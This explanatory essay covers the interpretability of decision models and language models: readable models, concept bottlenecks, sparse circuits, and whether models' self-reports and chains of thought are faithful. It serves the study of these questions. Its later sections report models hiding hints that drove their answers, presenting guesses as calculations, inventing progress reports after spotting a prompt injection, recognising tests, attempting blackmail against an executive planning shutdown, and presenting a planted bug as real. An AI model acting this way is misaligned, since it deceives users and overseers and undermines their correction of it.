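The lender could remove all these discrepancies by using the tree to make the decisions. The path through the tree would then be the actual cause of the refusal. On Craven and Shavlik's four tasks, this would have lowered accuracy by between 1.4 and 3.0 percentage points.

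### Rudin's argument for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones. If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, she argues, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and someone who receives an explanation can't tell whether theirs is wrong.

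The usual reply is that readable models are less accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that this is necessarily so. One of her examples is a complete model for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
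- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 facts about each person. Long questionnaires are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of the answers, about 73 per cent of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error. Anyone reading the short list can also see that its first rule treats men differently from women, and can object to it.

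No person wrote the list. A program called CORELS found it by searching for the rules that minimise

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ sets the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, but mathematical shortcuts let the program discard most of them unexamined, and it took less than a minute on the Florida data.

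This example is weaker evidence about neural networks than it looks because, as Rudin notes, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it would probably be readable if its owner published it. Her evidence from lending is more relevant. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that the readable models performed as well as the black boxes, and her team won a prize with a readable one. In an earlier project on failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different methods varied by at most 1 per cent. Being able to read the results helped her team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more.

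Rudin also gives a general reason to expect that readable models can perform well. Many quite different models often perform almost equally well on the same data, and she calls this collection a Rashomon set. A larger and more varied set is more likely to contain a simple model. This is a good reason to look for one, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease results partly support Rudin. C4.5 built a tree that was right 71.0 per cent of the time, while TREPAN found one with fewer questions that was right 81.8 per cent of the time. Rudin blames C4.5's kind of failure on programs that choose one question at a time without considering the tree as a whole. But TREPAN needed the network to find the better tree, and the network was more accurate than TREPAN's tree on all four tasks. A lender can only find out whether a readable model would be less accurate by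 testing both kinds of model on its own data. One of Rudin's policy proposals would require this comparison by making organisations that use a black box report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

### Photographs and text

Rudin makes her strongest claim about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of incomes and debts. In a photograph, by contrast, a single pixel means very little, so a rule about five pixels would be short but useless. Rudin accepts that deep networks have greatly improved accuracy on images, and that readability is much harder to define there.

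Rudin and her colleagues changed the network by adding a layer that stores parts of training photographs as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. The network compares parts of a new photograph with these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities to identify the species. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were built from. The network uses these similarities to decide, so the explanation accurately describes that part of the decision.

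The explanation covers only the later steps of the computation, because an ordinary network still calculates how similar two birds' heads are. Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks can rely on patterns too faint for people to see. Such a pattern could make the network rate two heads as similar when a birdwatcher could not tell why.

Text raises the same difficulty. Even Søgaard's simple film-review classifier is impossible to follow on a very long review. Language models also have to write, and nobody has found a short list of rules that can produce text as good as theirs.

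### Making a network go through named concepts

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) takes a middle way. The network may use unreadable steps to interpret the raw input, but it must then produce a score for each concept on a list that people have chosen. The final decision depends only on those scores:

input → concepts → decision

A lender's network might read an applicant's bank statements and produce scores for "irregular income", "heavy debt" and "missed payments". A short formula would then turn the three scores into an approval or a refusal. This takes extra work, because someone first has to label the concepts in the training data.

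This design lets a person correct a concept and see the decision change. In a test on knee X-rays, supplying the correct values for two concepts reduced the model's typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested a version in which the network describes a photograph in words and a second model classifies the description. For the 20 classes that the system most often got wrong, the researchers added one concept from the correct class to each caption. Accuracy on a collection of flower photographs rose from 60.6 to 72.8 per cent, and gains elsewhere were similar. The researchers had to know the right answer to choose the concept, so the test shows that the words affect the decision, but not that users could improve accuracy this much.

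### Information that leaks through the concepts

The concept scores may contain more information than their names suggest. Suppose two applicants both have heavy debts, but the lender's network scores the one from a rich district 0.7 and the one from a poor district 0.9. Both scores count as "yes, heavy debt", so the network has labelled the concept perfectly. If the final formula refuses anyone above 0.8, the applicants' districts determine who gets the loan, but the printed explanation will still be "heavy debt". Researchers call this leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example of a model that recognised men in pictures partly by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

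*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) traces the problem to passing on graded scores instead of yes-or-no answers. The risk is clear when designers train both halves of the model together, because training then rewards any change to the scores that improves the final decision. Rounding every score to yes or no would stop the leak in the example, since 0.7 and 0.9 both become 1, but it would also discard legitimate information about how heavy the debts are.

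Leakage doesn't reduce accuracy, so it is easy to overlook. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* proposes training one simple classifier on the true concept labels and another on the model's scores. The scores contain mistakes, so the second classifier ought to do no better than the first. If it does better, the scores must contain something beyond the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) states the same condition mathematically:

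I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another, *Ĉ* is the model's score for a concept, *C* is the true concept and *Y* is the correct decision. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) built a measure on similar principles but tested it mainly on artificial data.

*In Defense of Information Leakage* explains why designers tolerate leakage. The chosen concepts may omit something the decision depends on, and a model limited to them may then become much less accurate. How much a lender gives up for readability therefore depends on how complete its list of concepts is. If the list has gaps, the lender must accept either worse decisions or explanations that leave out part of the cause.

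### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

Language models need a very long list of named concepts. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes CB-LLM, a design that gives the model a second channel for whatever the named concepts miss and trains that channel to contain as little as possible about those concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, used a related idea in Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights from the company Guide Labs. They merged hundreds of millions of document tags into more than 33,000 concepts, then trained a program to label over a trillion tokens of text with those concepts.

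In Steerling-8B, the score of each possible token is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts, an "unknown" channel and a remainder. A user can see which concepts contributed most to a token and can strengthen or suppress them. The more of the sum that comes from named concepts, the more this explains. Madsen and colleagues report that more of the prediction passes through the concepts in larger models.

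The company also trained models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer slightly reduced performance, and the loss did not grow with model size. On standard tests, Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times more computing power. The first comparison is better evidence of the layer's effect on performance, because the open models differ from Steerling-8B in many other ways. Both comparisons rely on the company's own measurements.

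A forum post, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look readable without the concepts having any real effect on its output. That seems too strong, since the concepts' contributions go directly into the sum. Leakage is a more serious worry, because a score labelled "contract law" might also carry other information. The concept layer also contains only 4 per cent of the model's weights. The rest determine which concepts to activate, and they are as unreadable as in an ordinary model.

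### A transformer made mostly of zeros

To make the earlier steps readable too, designers have to restrict the whole network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers to predict Python code, and after each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the most restricted models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero. Each unit then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for training to spread a concept across many units.

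The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do the task when every other part was frozen at its average activation. When the researchers froze only the circuit instead, performance collapsed. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

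The circuit for quotation marks has just nine connections. One unit fires at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the text, an attention step uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value, which determines the closing mark.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An explanation is much more convincing when it correctly predicts an unexpected error than when it only fits known results.

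These are the clearest accounts of a language model's steps so far, but each took a researcher about a day, and the team chose three tasks that looked simple. The restricted models also needed 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than ordinary models of the same ability, because chips multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly but gain little speed from zeros scattered among them. Gao and colleagues conclude that it won't be feasible to build the most capable models this way.

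The researchers hope to use sparse models to study ordinary ones. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with mappings that translated activations between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on punctuation at the end of a line.

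The circuits may not show what the models actually do. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduced the main results but also found evidence that the circuits differ from the models' true computations. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their test was imperfect. Freezing the rest of the network at its average removes variation that normally affects the circuit. When they let those parts vary as they do on ordinary text, the test became much harder to pass.

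Later work has extended the approach without removing its main limits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many single weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, unlike those in ordinary models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) found readable circuits for concrete concepts in stories, but its model was too small to yield circuits for a wide range of abstract concepts. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that these models are still hard to keep readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights and still need far more computing power than ordinary models.

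The refused borrower's application is a short table of meaningful facts, and on such data a fully readable model may be just as accurate as an unreadable one. If the lender fed her bank statements or emails to a language model instead, it could make the last step readable fairly easily, but nobody can yet offer it a capable model that is readable all the way through.

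## When a network describes its own steps, is the description true?

People who cannot follow a language model's internal steps can ask the model what it did. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 95. The explanation was clear and its arithmetic was correct, but neither of the two paths that Lindsey and colleagues had traced inside Haiku carries a 1.

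Lindsey and colleagues think Haiku learned to add and learned to explain addition separately. Its training text contains many explanations of the school method, so in learning to predict that text, it also learned to write similar explanations. To learn addition, it only had to produce right answers, by whatever method. Ordinary training doesn't reward an explanation for matching the method that produced the answer.

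A model's description of its own steps could still be true. Attention layers can retrieve activations from earlier in a text, so Haiku may still have had access to information about how it added the numbers when it wrote its explanation. To test whether models ever use such information, researchers change something that affects a model's answers and check whether its description changes too.

### Hints that go unmentioned

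The text that a language model writes before its answer, called a chain of thought, can affect the answer because the model rereads it while writing. A chain of thought might therefore seem more trustworthy than an explanation given afterwards, but it can omit other things that affect the answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested this by giving a model a multiple-choice question, then the same question with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model chose B without the hint and C with it, they inferred that it had used the hint. They then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases, and the open model DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both mentioned it less often on the harder of two sets of questions.

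The researchers also trained a model in six settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. It learned to follow the hint on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time.

A lender could run a similar test without looking inside its model by submitting the same application twice in different typefaces. If the decision changed but both chains of thought discussed only income and debt, the lender would know that the written reasons were incomplete.

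Lindsey and colleagues traced a related case inside Haiku. They asked it to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and round down, and told it that they had got 4 by hand. Haiku has no way to calculate such a cosine. It wrote down 0.8, multiplied by 5 and got 4. The trace showed that it had found the 0.8 by dividing the suggested answer by 5. When they replaced the cosine with the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can work out, the trace matched the written steps. The same model can therefore write two similar-looking chains of thought, one that describes its calculation and one that presents a guess as a calculation.

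The hint experiments are limited because a capable model may be able to answer a multiple-choice question without writing anything first. Its chain of thought can then leave out the real cause without affecting its answer. A model is more likely to depend on what it writes when a problem has too many steps to do internally, and later experiments with Claude Sonnet 4.5 support this.

### Asking a model for its preferences

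The evidence so far concerns what models say without being asked. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested how accurately models can describe what drives their choices when asked directly. The researchers put known causes into the models so that they could check the answers.

They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom always made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats. The options in each kind of choice differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers gave every attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. A character always chose the option with the higher score:

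score = weight₁ × attribute₁ + … + weight₅ × attribute₅

In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose Macbeth judges flats by two attributes, giving floor area a weight of 80 and ceiling height a weight of −50. On a scale from 0 to 1, one flat has values of 0.9 for floor area and 0.2 for ceiling height, so it scores 80 × 0.9 − 50 × 0.2 = 62. Another has values of 0.5 and 0.9 and scores −5, so Macbeth chooses the first.

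The researchers trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, but never showed them the weights behind those choices. They then worked out from the models' new choices which weights the models were using. They asked the models to state those weights in separate conversations, so a model could not work them out by looking back at its choices. It also could not rely on common sense, since a character was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

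The stated weights correlated moderately with the actual ones, at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. A correlation of 1 would mean that the stated and actual weights rose and fell exactly in step, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. Copies of the models that had not learned the preferences scored 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models were not just guessing what most people would want.

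After the researchers showed the models correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The researchers then tried 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. The models had learned no special preferences for these characters, so they relied on what they already assumed. Training in self-report raised the correlation for the new characters from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest reported correlation for people is about 0.80.

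A correlation of 0.46 means that the stated weights account for about a fifth of the variation in the actual ones, and 0.71 means about half. This is an improvement, but a borrower given such a report would still be missing much of what drove the decision. The results for Jean Valjean are also weaker evidence of self-knowledge than those for Macbeth. A model may assume that a poor man wants cheap cereal, and this assumption could shape both its choices and its report, even if the report draws on nothing about how it chose. In that case, training might have improved the reports partly by teaching the model how to use the scale.

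Even for the invented preferences, Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Learning to choose like Macbeth might also have taught them to describe Macbeth's tastes correctly. The description would then be accurate, but the choices and the description would have separate causes.

### Accurate for the wrong reason

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) distinguish two properties of a self-report. A report is accurate if it matches the behaviour, and grounded if the process it describes also produced the report. They use the word "introspection" only for reports that are both. A report can be accurate without being grounded. For example, a clerk who tells every refused applicant "It was your debts" will be right about a woman with heavy debts, but he would have told her the same thing if the typeface on her form had caused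 the refusal, so his being right gives her no reason to trust him.

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the preference experiment on the Qwen3 family of open models. Models of every size they tried, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights, learned to choose well. Only the largest began to describe its new preferences accurately without any training in self-report. Two of the middle-sized models ended with reports that were negatively correlated with their choices. The researchers cannot explain this.

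The largest model learned to act on the intended preferences long before it learned to report its preferences accurately. Early in training, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. A model can therefore act consistently on a preference while describing it poorly. Later in training, the two correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, respectively.

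Atkinson and colleagues looked for a physical difference between the two stages. They trained the models by adding small sets of extra weights, called adapters, to each layer, then removed the adapters a few layers at a time. In the later model, the preferences were five or six layers earlier than before. The researchers suspect that existing machinery for putting things into words can use a preference only if it is available early enough. A second experiment, on a model with 14 billion weights and 40 layers, supports this. The model's reports were inaccurate when the researchers trained all its layers, but much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

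The researchers next tested whether someone could identify the models that report accurately without reading their reports. They trained 32 pairs of models, each on a single new character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported accurately. For every model, the researchers estimated how much each part of its adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two sets of contributions were. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the others (1 would mean the same pattern of contributions). Reporting depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

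The researchers ran a more direct test by switching parts of the adapters on and off. They kept only the parts that mattered most for one task and ran the model on the other. Accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than inaccurate ones to recover a given share of the adapter's effect. This is good evidence that choosing and reporting shared a cause in the accurate models, which the correlations from GPT-4o could not have established.

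The test distinguishes accurate from inaccurate models better as groups than individually, because their similarity scores overlap. An accurate model with a low score might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", which arrives at the right description by an unrelated process. All the accurate models were also built on the later stage of the large model and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier stage, so anything else that changed between the stages could have contributed to the difference. The preferences were simple sums of five terms, and nobody yet knows whether the method would work for a model's account of a more complex decision, such as refusing a loan after reading twenty pages of bank statements.

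### A lens for words that a model has not written

If a model's descriptions of itself depend on particular activations, researchers should be able to find those activations and change them. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used a tool they call the Jacobian lens to find activation patterns that make a model more likely to produce a given word, either immediately or later in the text.

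The lens reads the running list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. Suppose a researcher raises one of these numbers slightly in a middle layer. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the scores of words that the model might produce. If a rise of 0.1 lifts the score for "spider" by 0.3 in one text and by 0.1 in another, the rates are 3 and 1, and the average is 2. A Jacobian is a table of such rates, with an entry for every combination of a number going in and a number coming out. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over 1,000 texts:

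J = average of (change in the last layer's numbers ÷ change in this layer's numbers)

To read the model's state at a particular point, they multiply its activations, h, by this table. They then apply W, the step that the model itself uses to turn the last layer's numbers into word scores. Apart from some rescaling, this gives

word scores = W × J × h

The highest-scoring words form the readout. Averaging across texts removes effects specific to one text and leaves the patterns that generally make the model ready to use a word if the occasion arises.

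For example, neither the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" nor the answer, "8", mentions a spider, but the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, the answer changed to "6". Across 50 prompts that needed an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

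Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for everything one can build by adding together a small number of these word patterns, usually no more than 25. J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. They compare it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information in the brain available for speech and deliberate thought.

### Which part of a concept reaches the report

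To test whether a model's reports come from the J-space, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model wrote "Soccer". When they swapped in the pattern for "Rugby", the model named rugby instead.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because the lens picks out patterns by their effect on the model's words. A fairer test is whether other patterns that carry the same concept would work equally well. So the researchers recorded the model's whole pattern for each concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside carried a median of 6 to 7 per cent of the pattern's variance. They then repeated the swap with each part at equal strength, using replacement concepts that were not among the model's ten most likely answers.

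Swapping the small part put the new concept among the five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the other part, which carried about 93 per cent of the variance, did so in 5 per cent. Even that effect depended on the J-space, because it disappeared when the researchers stopped the new concept from entering the J-space in later layers.

In another test, the researchers told the model that they might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. While it read this message, they added the pattern for "lightning", and it reported lightning. The word did not appear elsewhere in its reply, so the pattern did not just force the word into the text. Across trials of this kind, switching off the 1 per cent of attention units that best relay J-space patterns between tokens cut the rate of correct reports from 54 to 9 per cent. Switching off the same number of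 random units did not reduce it.

In these cases, the model's reports depended on its internal state, at least in the sense that changing the state changed the report. But the model was reporting a concept, such as a sport or a planted word, whereas Haiku gave an inaccurate report when someone asked it for its method.

### Writing in Spanish while naming French

Gurnee and colleagues next gave the model Spanish passages that never named the language, and asked different questions about them in separate runs. In each run, they replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read the question.

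| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | Detected | Detected |

Across eight passages, the swap almost always changed the answers to the first four kinds of question and left the last two tasks mostly unaffected. The lens showed the language's name about equally often in all six, so the pattern was present during the continuation even though the continuation did not depend on it.

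After the swap, the model named French as the language of a text but could still continue the text in Spanish. It used different internal information to name the language and to write the continuation, though the two sources normally agree. A self-description can therefore be based on real information inside the model and still be wrong about the process that produces its behaviour.

Information can also be missing from the J-space until somebody asks for it. When a model continues a text whose lines are all about the same length, it has to track the number of characters to break the lines in the right place. The lens showed no numbers while Sonnet 4.5 was doing this. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65" but did not move the line breaks, so the count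 the model reported was not the one it used to break lines.

People, too, often give invented accounts of their own mental processes. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed the global workspace theory, think a similar division between processes and accounts of them may exist in Claude, though they add that the evidence is not yet sufficient (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a commentary that Anthropic invited). Such a division could explain Haiku's mistake about addition.

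One experiment fits their suggestion. When the larger model Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed the results of the steps (21, then 42, then 49) in successive layers. It did not show how the model added 4 and 17, which is the sort of thing Haiku got wrong. A model might therefore be able to report its intermediate results correctly but have no access to how it obtained each one. This remains a conjecture, because no experiment has yet used the lens to trace an addition and its explanation in the same model.

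### What a model loses without the J-space

Swapping one pattern tests only one concept, so Gurnee and colleagues studied what the J-space does as a whole by removing the ten strongest word patterns at every token across a range of middle layers. They kept the pattern for any word the model was about to write, to disrupt its reasoning rather than its output.

The model still wrote fluently. It could judge whether a review was favourable, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage about as well as before. Its accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step, such as the one about the spider, fell from nearly perfect to near zero when the researchers applied the removal to the widest range of layers. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5.

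Writing a chain of thought made up for some of the loss. On school mathematics problems, the model did much better with one than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues take this to mean that the model wrote down what it would otherwise have had to hold in the J-space. If so, the written steps helped produce the answer, unlike the invented cosine. This is consistent with the experiments with hints, because a chain of thought can be necessary for reaching an answer and still leave out something that influenced that answer.

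Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, illustrates how widely the model uses these patterns. Replacing "France" with "China" gave the right new answers to questions about the capital, language, continent and currency. But the same sort of swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials across 16 kinds of question, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or that the lens has the wrong patterns for them. Either would make the lens less useful for checking an account of addition.

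Removing part of the J-space also made models describe their own experience in a flatter, more mechanical way, with much less mention of feeling. The same thing happened when the researchers asked them to describe a person opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years. So models may use the same resources to describe their own inner lives as they use to describe a character in a story, and the richness of a self-description is no evidence that it is true.

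### Reasons that stayed out of the text

The lens can also show what a model leaves out. In one test of Opus 4.5, an automated examiner supplied fake search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. While the model was reading them, the lens showed "fake", "fraud" and "injection" (a prompt injection is text planted to manipulate a model). The model had apparently recognised the results as a trick, but it gave the user no sign of this. In its reply, it ignored the results and reported invented progress in interpretability instead.

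Another experiment shows that a model can readily argue for a choice it did not make. Gurnee and colleagues first found out which of two outcomes Sonnet 4.5 preferred in cases with no agreed answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then started the model's reply with a statement that it chose the other one. In 88 per cent of cases, the model argued for the option it had rejected. Its argument did not mention the real cause of the choice, which was that a researcher had typed it. Just after the typed choice, the lens often showed the word "BUT". This rarely happened when the researchers had typed the model's preferred option.

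Sometimes a model's stated reason does affect its behaviour. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It never tried to blackmail him in 180 runs, and in 71 per cent of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed the patterns for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the model mentioned a test in only 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180.

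So the suspicion in the chain of thought helped cause the good behaviour. It was only part of the cause, because the altered model still refused in 93 per cent of runs, usually on the ground that blackmail is wrong. Testing whether that second reason was also a cause would require removing it in the same way.

### Changing behaviour by changing what a model would say

If a model reasons with the same patterns it uses for its reports, training it to report differently should change how it reasons. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Haiku 4.5. They interrupted it during various tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical considerations that applied to the case. They did not train its behaviour in the tasks.

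They then tested the model without stopping it. In one set of cases, an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one, and Haiku had to continue from there and report on progress. After training, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 0 is an open admission and 1 is presenting the fake bug as real. The lens now showed words such as "ethical" and "honestly" before the model had written anything. When the researchers removed a set of these patterns, the score rose back to 0.22.

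A second test, in which the model was instructed to deceive users, gave a weaker result. Training reduced the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the patterns raised it only to 0.23. The removal also made the untrained model more deceptive, so some of the rise may be unrelated to training. Still, both results are evidence that what a model would say about a situation is sometimes connected to what it does there. After this training, Haiku's ethical reflections were connected to its behavior, unlike its explanation of addition.

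### How much the lens misses

Outside researchers have found the main result convincing but disagree about how much it shows. Anthropic chose the commentators, though it also released its code, and Neel Nanda replicated some of the findings on an open model. Dehaene and colleagues call the discovery a landmark. Four other researchers in the same collection, including Dillon Plunkett, who co-authored both preference studies, are more cautious. They accept that some patterns in these models are unusually available for reasoning and report, but they are less sure that these patterns form one connected system. Different patterns might become available through different mechanisms, perhaps one for arithmetic and another for creative writing.

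They also point out that the lens takes its categories from the model's vocabulary. "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" may have separate patterns despite meaning much the same, while a concept such as "sheepdog" may have no pattern of its own. Gurnee and colleagues recognise this problem and have begun to extend the lens to phrases. Some readouts make no sense to them, and in roughly the first third of the layers nearly all are noise. They do not know whether the lens fails to read those layers or the layers contain nothing that a model could put into words.

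The experiments with Spanish text and line lengths show a more basic limit. A well-practised process can run without using the J-space, so it may not show up in either the lens's output or the model's own report. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful habit might therefore escape notice if training had reinforced it enough. They have no rule for predicting which tasks will involve the J-space, and do not know what makes a pattern enter it.

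The lens also lists words without showing how they are related. If a lender's language model refused the woman's application and the readout contained "debt", "risk" and "refuse", this would show that those concepts were active, but not that the model refused her because of her debts. To establish that, someone would have to change the "debt" pattern, or the debts on her application, and see whether the decision changed.

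## Is disclosing steps the same as giving reasons?

A thermostat set to 19 degrees contains a strip of two metals joined together. As the room cools, one metal shrinks more than the other, so the strip bends until it touches a contact and switches on the boiler. This description covers every step accurately, and anyone can follow it, but it includes no reason for heating the room. The strip would bend the same way in an empty house. If there is a reason, it belongs to whoever set the dial, who may want to keep a baby warm.

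A judge, by contrast, can give reasons without disclosing the steps her brain took to reach a decision. Suppose she orders a tenant to leave his flat, and writes that he has paid no rent for six months, that the landlord gave him proper notice and that the law allows eviction in such cases. She couldn't describe what her brain cells did, but the tenant can still use her reasons to challenge the decision. He might produce receipts for the rent, or appeal on the ground that the notice came a day late.

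Large networks are hard to explain partly because they take too many steps for anyone to read. But a thermostat takes only three or four steps, and those don't amount to a reason, so a readable record of a network's steps might not give a reason either.

### What people want when they ask "why?"

Müller writes that an applicant who asks why a bank's system rejected her credit card application wants a justification as well as a cause. An answer that gives only the cause can be true but useless to her. Similarly, someone could explain a judge's signature on an eviction order by describing the muscles in the judge's hand, but the tenant would still not know why he has to leave.

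The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that when people act for a reason, that reason is one of the causes of their action. Otherwise there would be no difference between acting for a reason and merely having one. The loan officer who refuses a woman a loan because he dislikes her, then cites her debts, has a good reason to refuse her but isn't acting on it. A record of what went on in his head could show whether her debts led to the refusal, but not whether heavy debt is a good ground for refusing anyone.

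Kasirzadeh (2019), in *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI*, lists several things that a rejected job applicant, Nora, might mean by "why?". She might want to know which facts about her caused the rejection, or which were only correlated with it. She might also be asking how the company turned her career into numbers, which past cases the network learned from, or what its designers trained it to predict. Suppose the company defines a good employee as one who stays for a long time, because replacing staff is expensive. "You have changed jobs often" may then be a true causal explanation of Nora's rejection. Whether it justifies the rejection depends on whether a company should choose people on that basis. The managers settled that before Nora applied, and their reasons are not in the network.

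Michele Loi, Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò want organisations to make such choices public. As Ganapini (2021) summarises their proposal in *Transparency as design publicity*, an organisation should state the goal of its system, how the designers translated that goal into mathematics, which values they built in and what they gave up for them, and how well the system did in tests. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò doubt that a list of the facts that would have changed a decision shows whether the decision was justified. Ganapini would keep such lists too, as a way of catching mistakes. She is right, because a published goal may justify a lender's policy of refusing people who are unlikely to repay, but it doesn't justify refusing a woman if the network did so because of the typeface on her form.

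### Explaining without opening the box

A judge can give reasons without knowing anything about her neurons. In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, the sociologist Esposito (2023) argues that a machine can also explain its decisions without anyone knowing its weights. She relies on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's account of communication, in which each person builds their own thoughts from what the other says or writes. No thought passes between them, and neither has access to the other's mind. This usually works well enough. When it doesn't, one person asks for an explanation, and the other rephrases the point or adds something that fits the request.

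Esposito treats an explanation as communication, which succeeds if the recipient understands enough to respond, object or take the matter further. People generally act first and explain later, if asked. She thinks machines can work the same way, with one process that reaches the decision and another that explains it in words, pictures or examples. The explanation will usually contain different information from what the machine used. Designers would not have to make a system simpler, and possibly less accurate, to explain it, and an engineer and a borrower could get different explanations of the same loan refusal.

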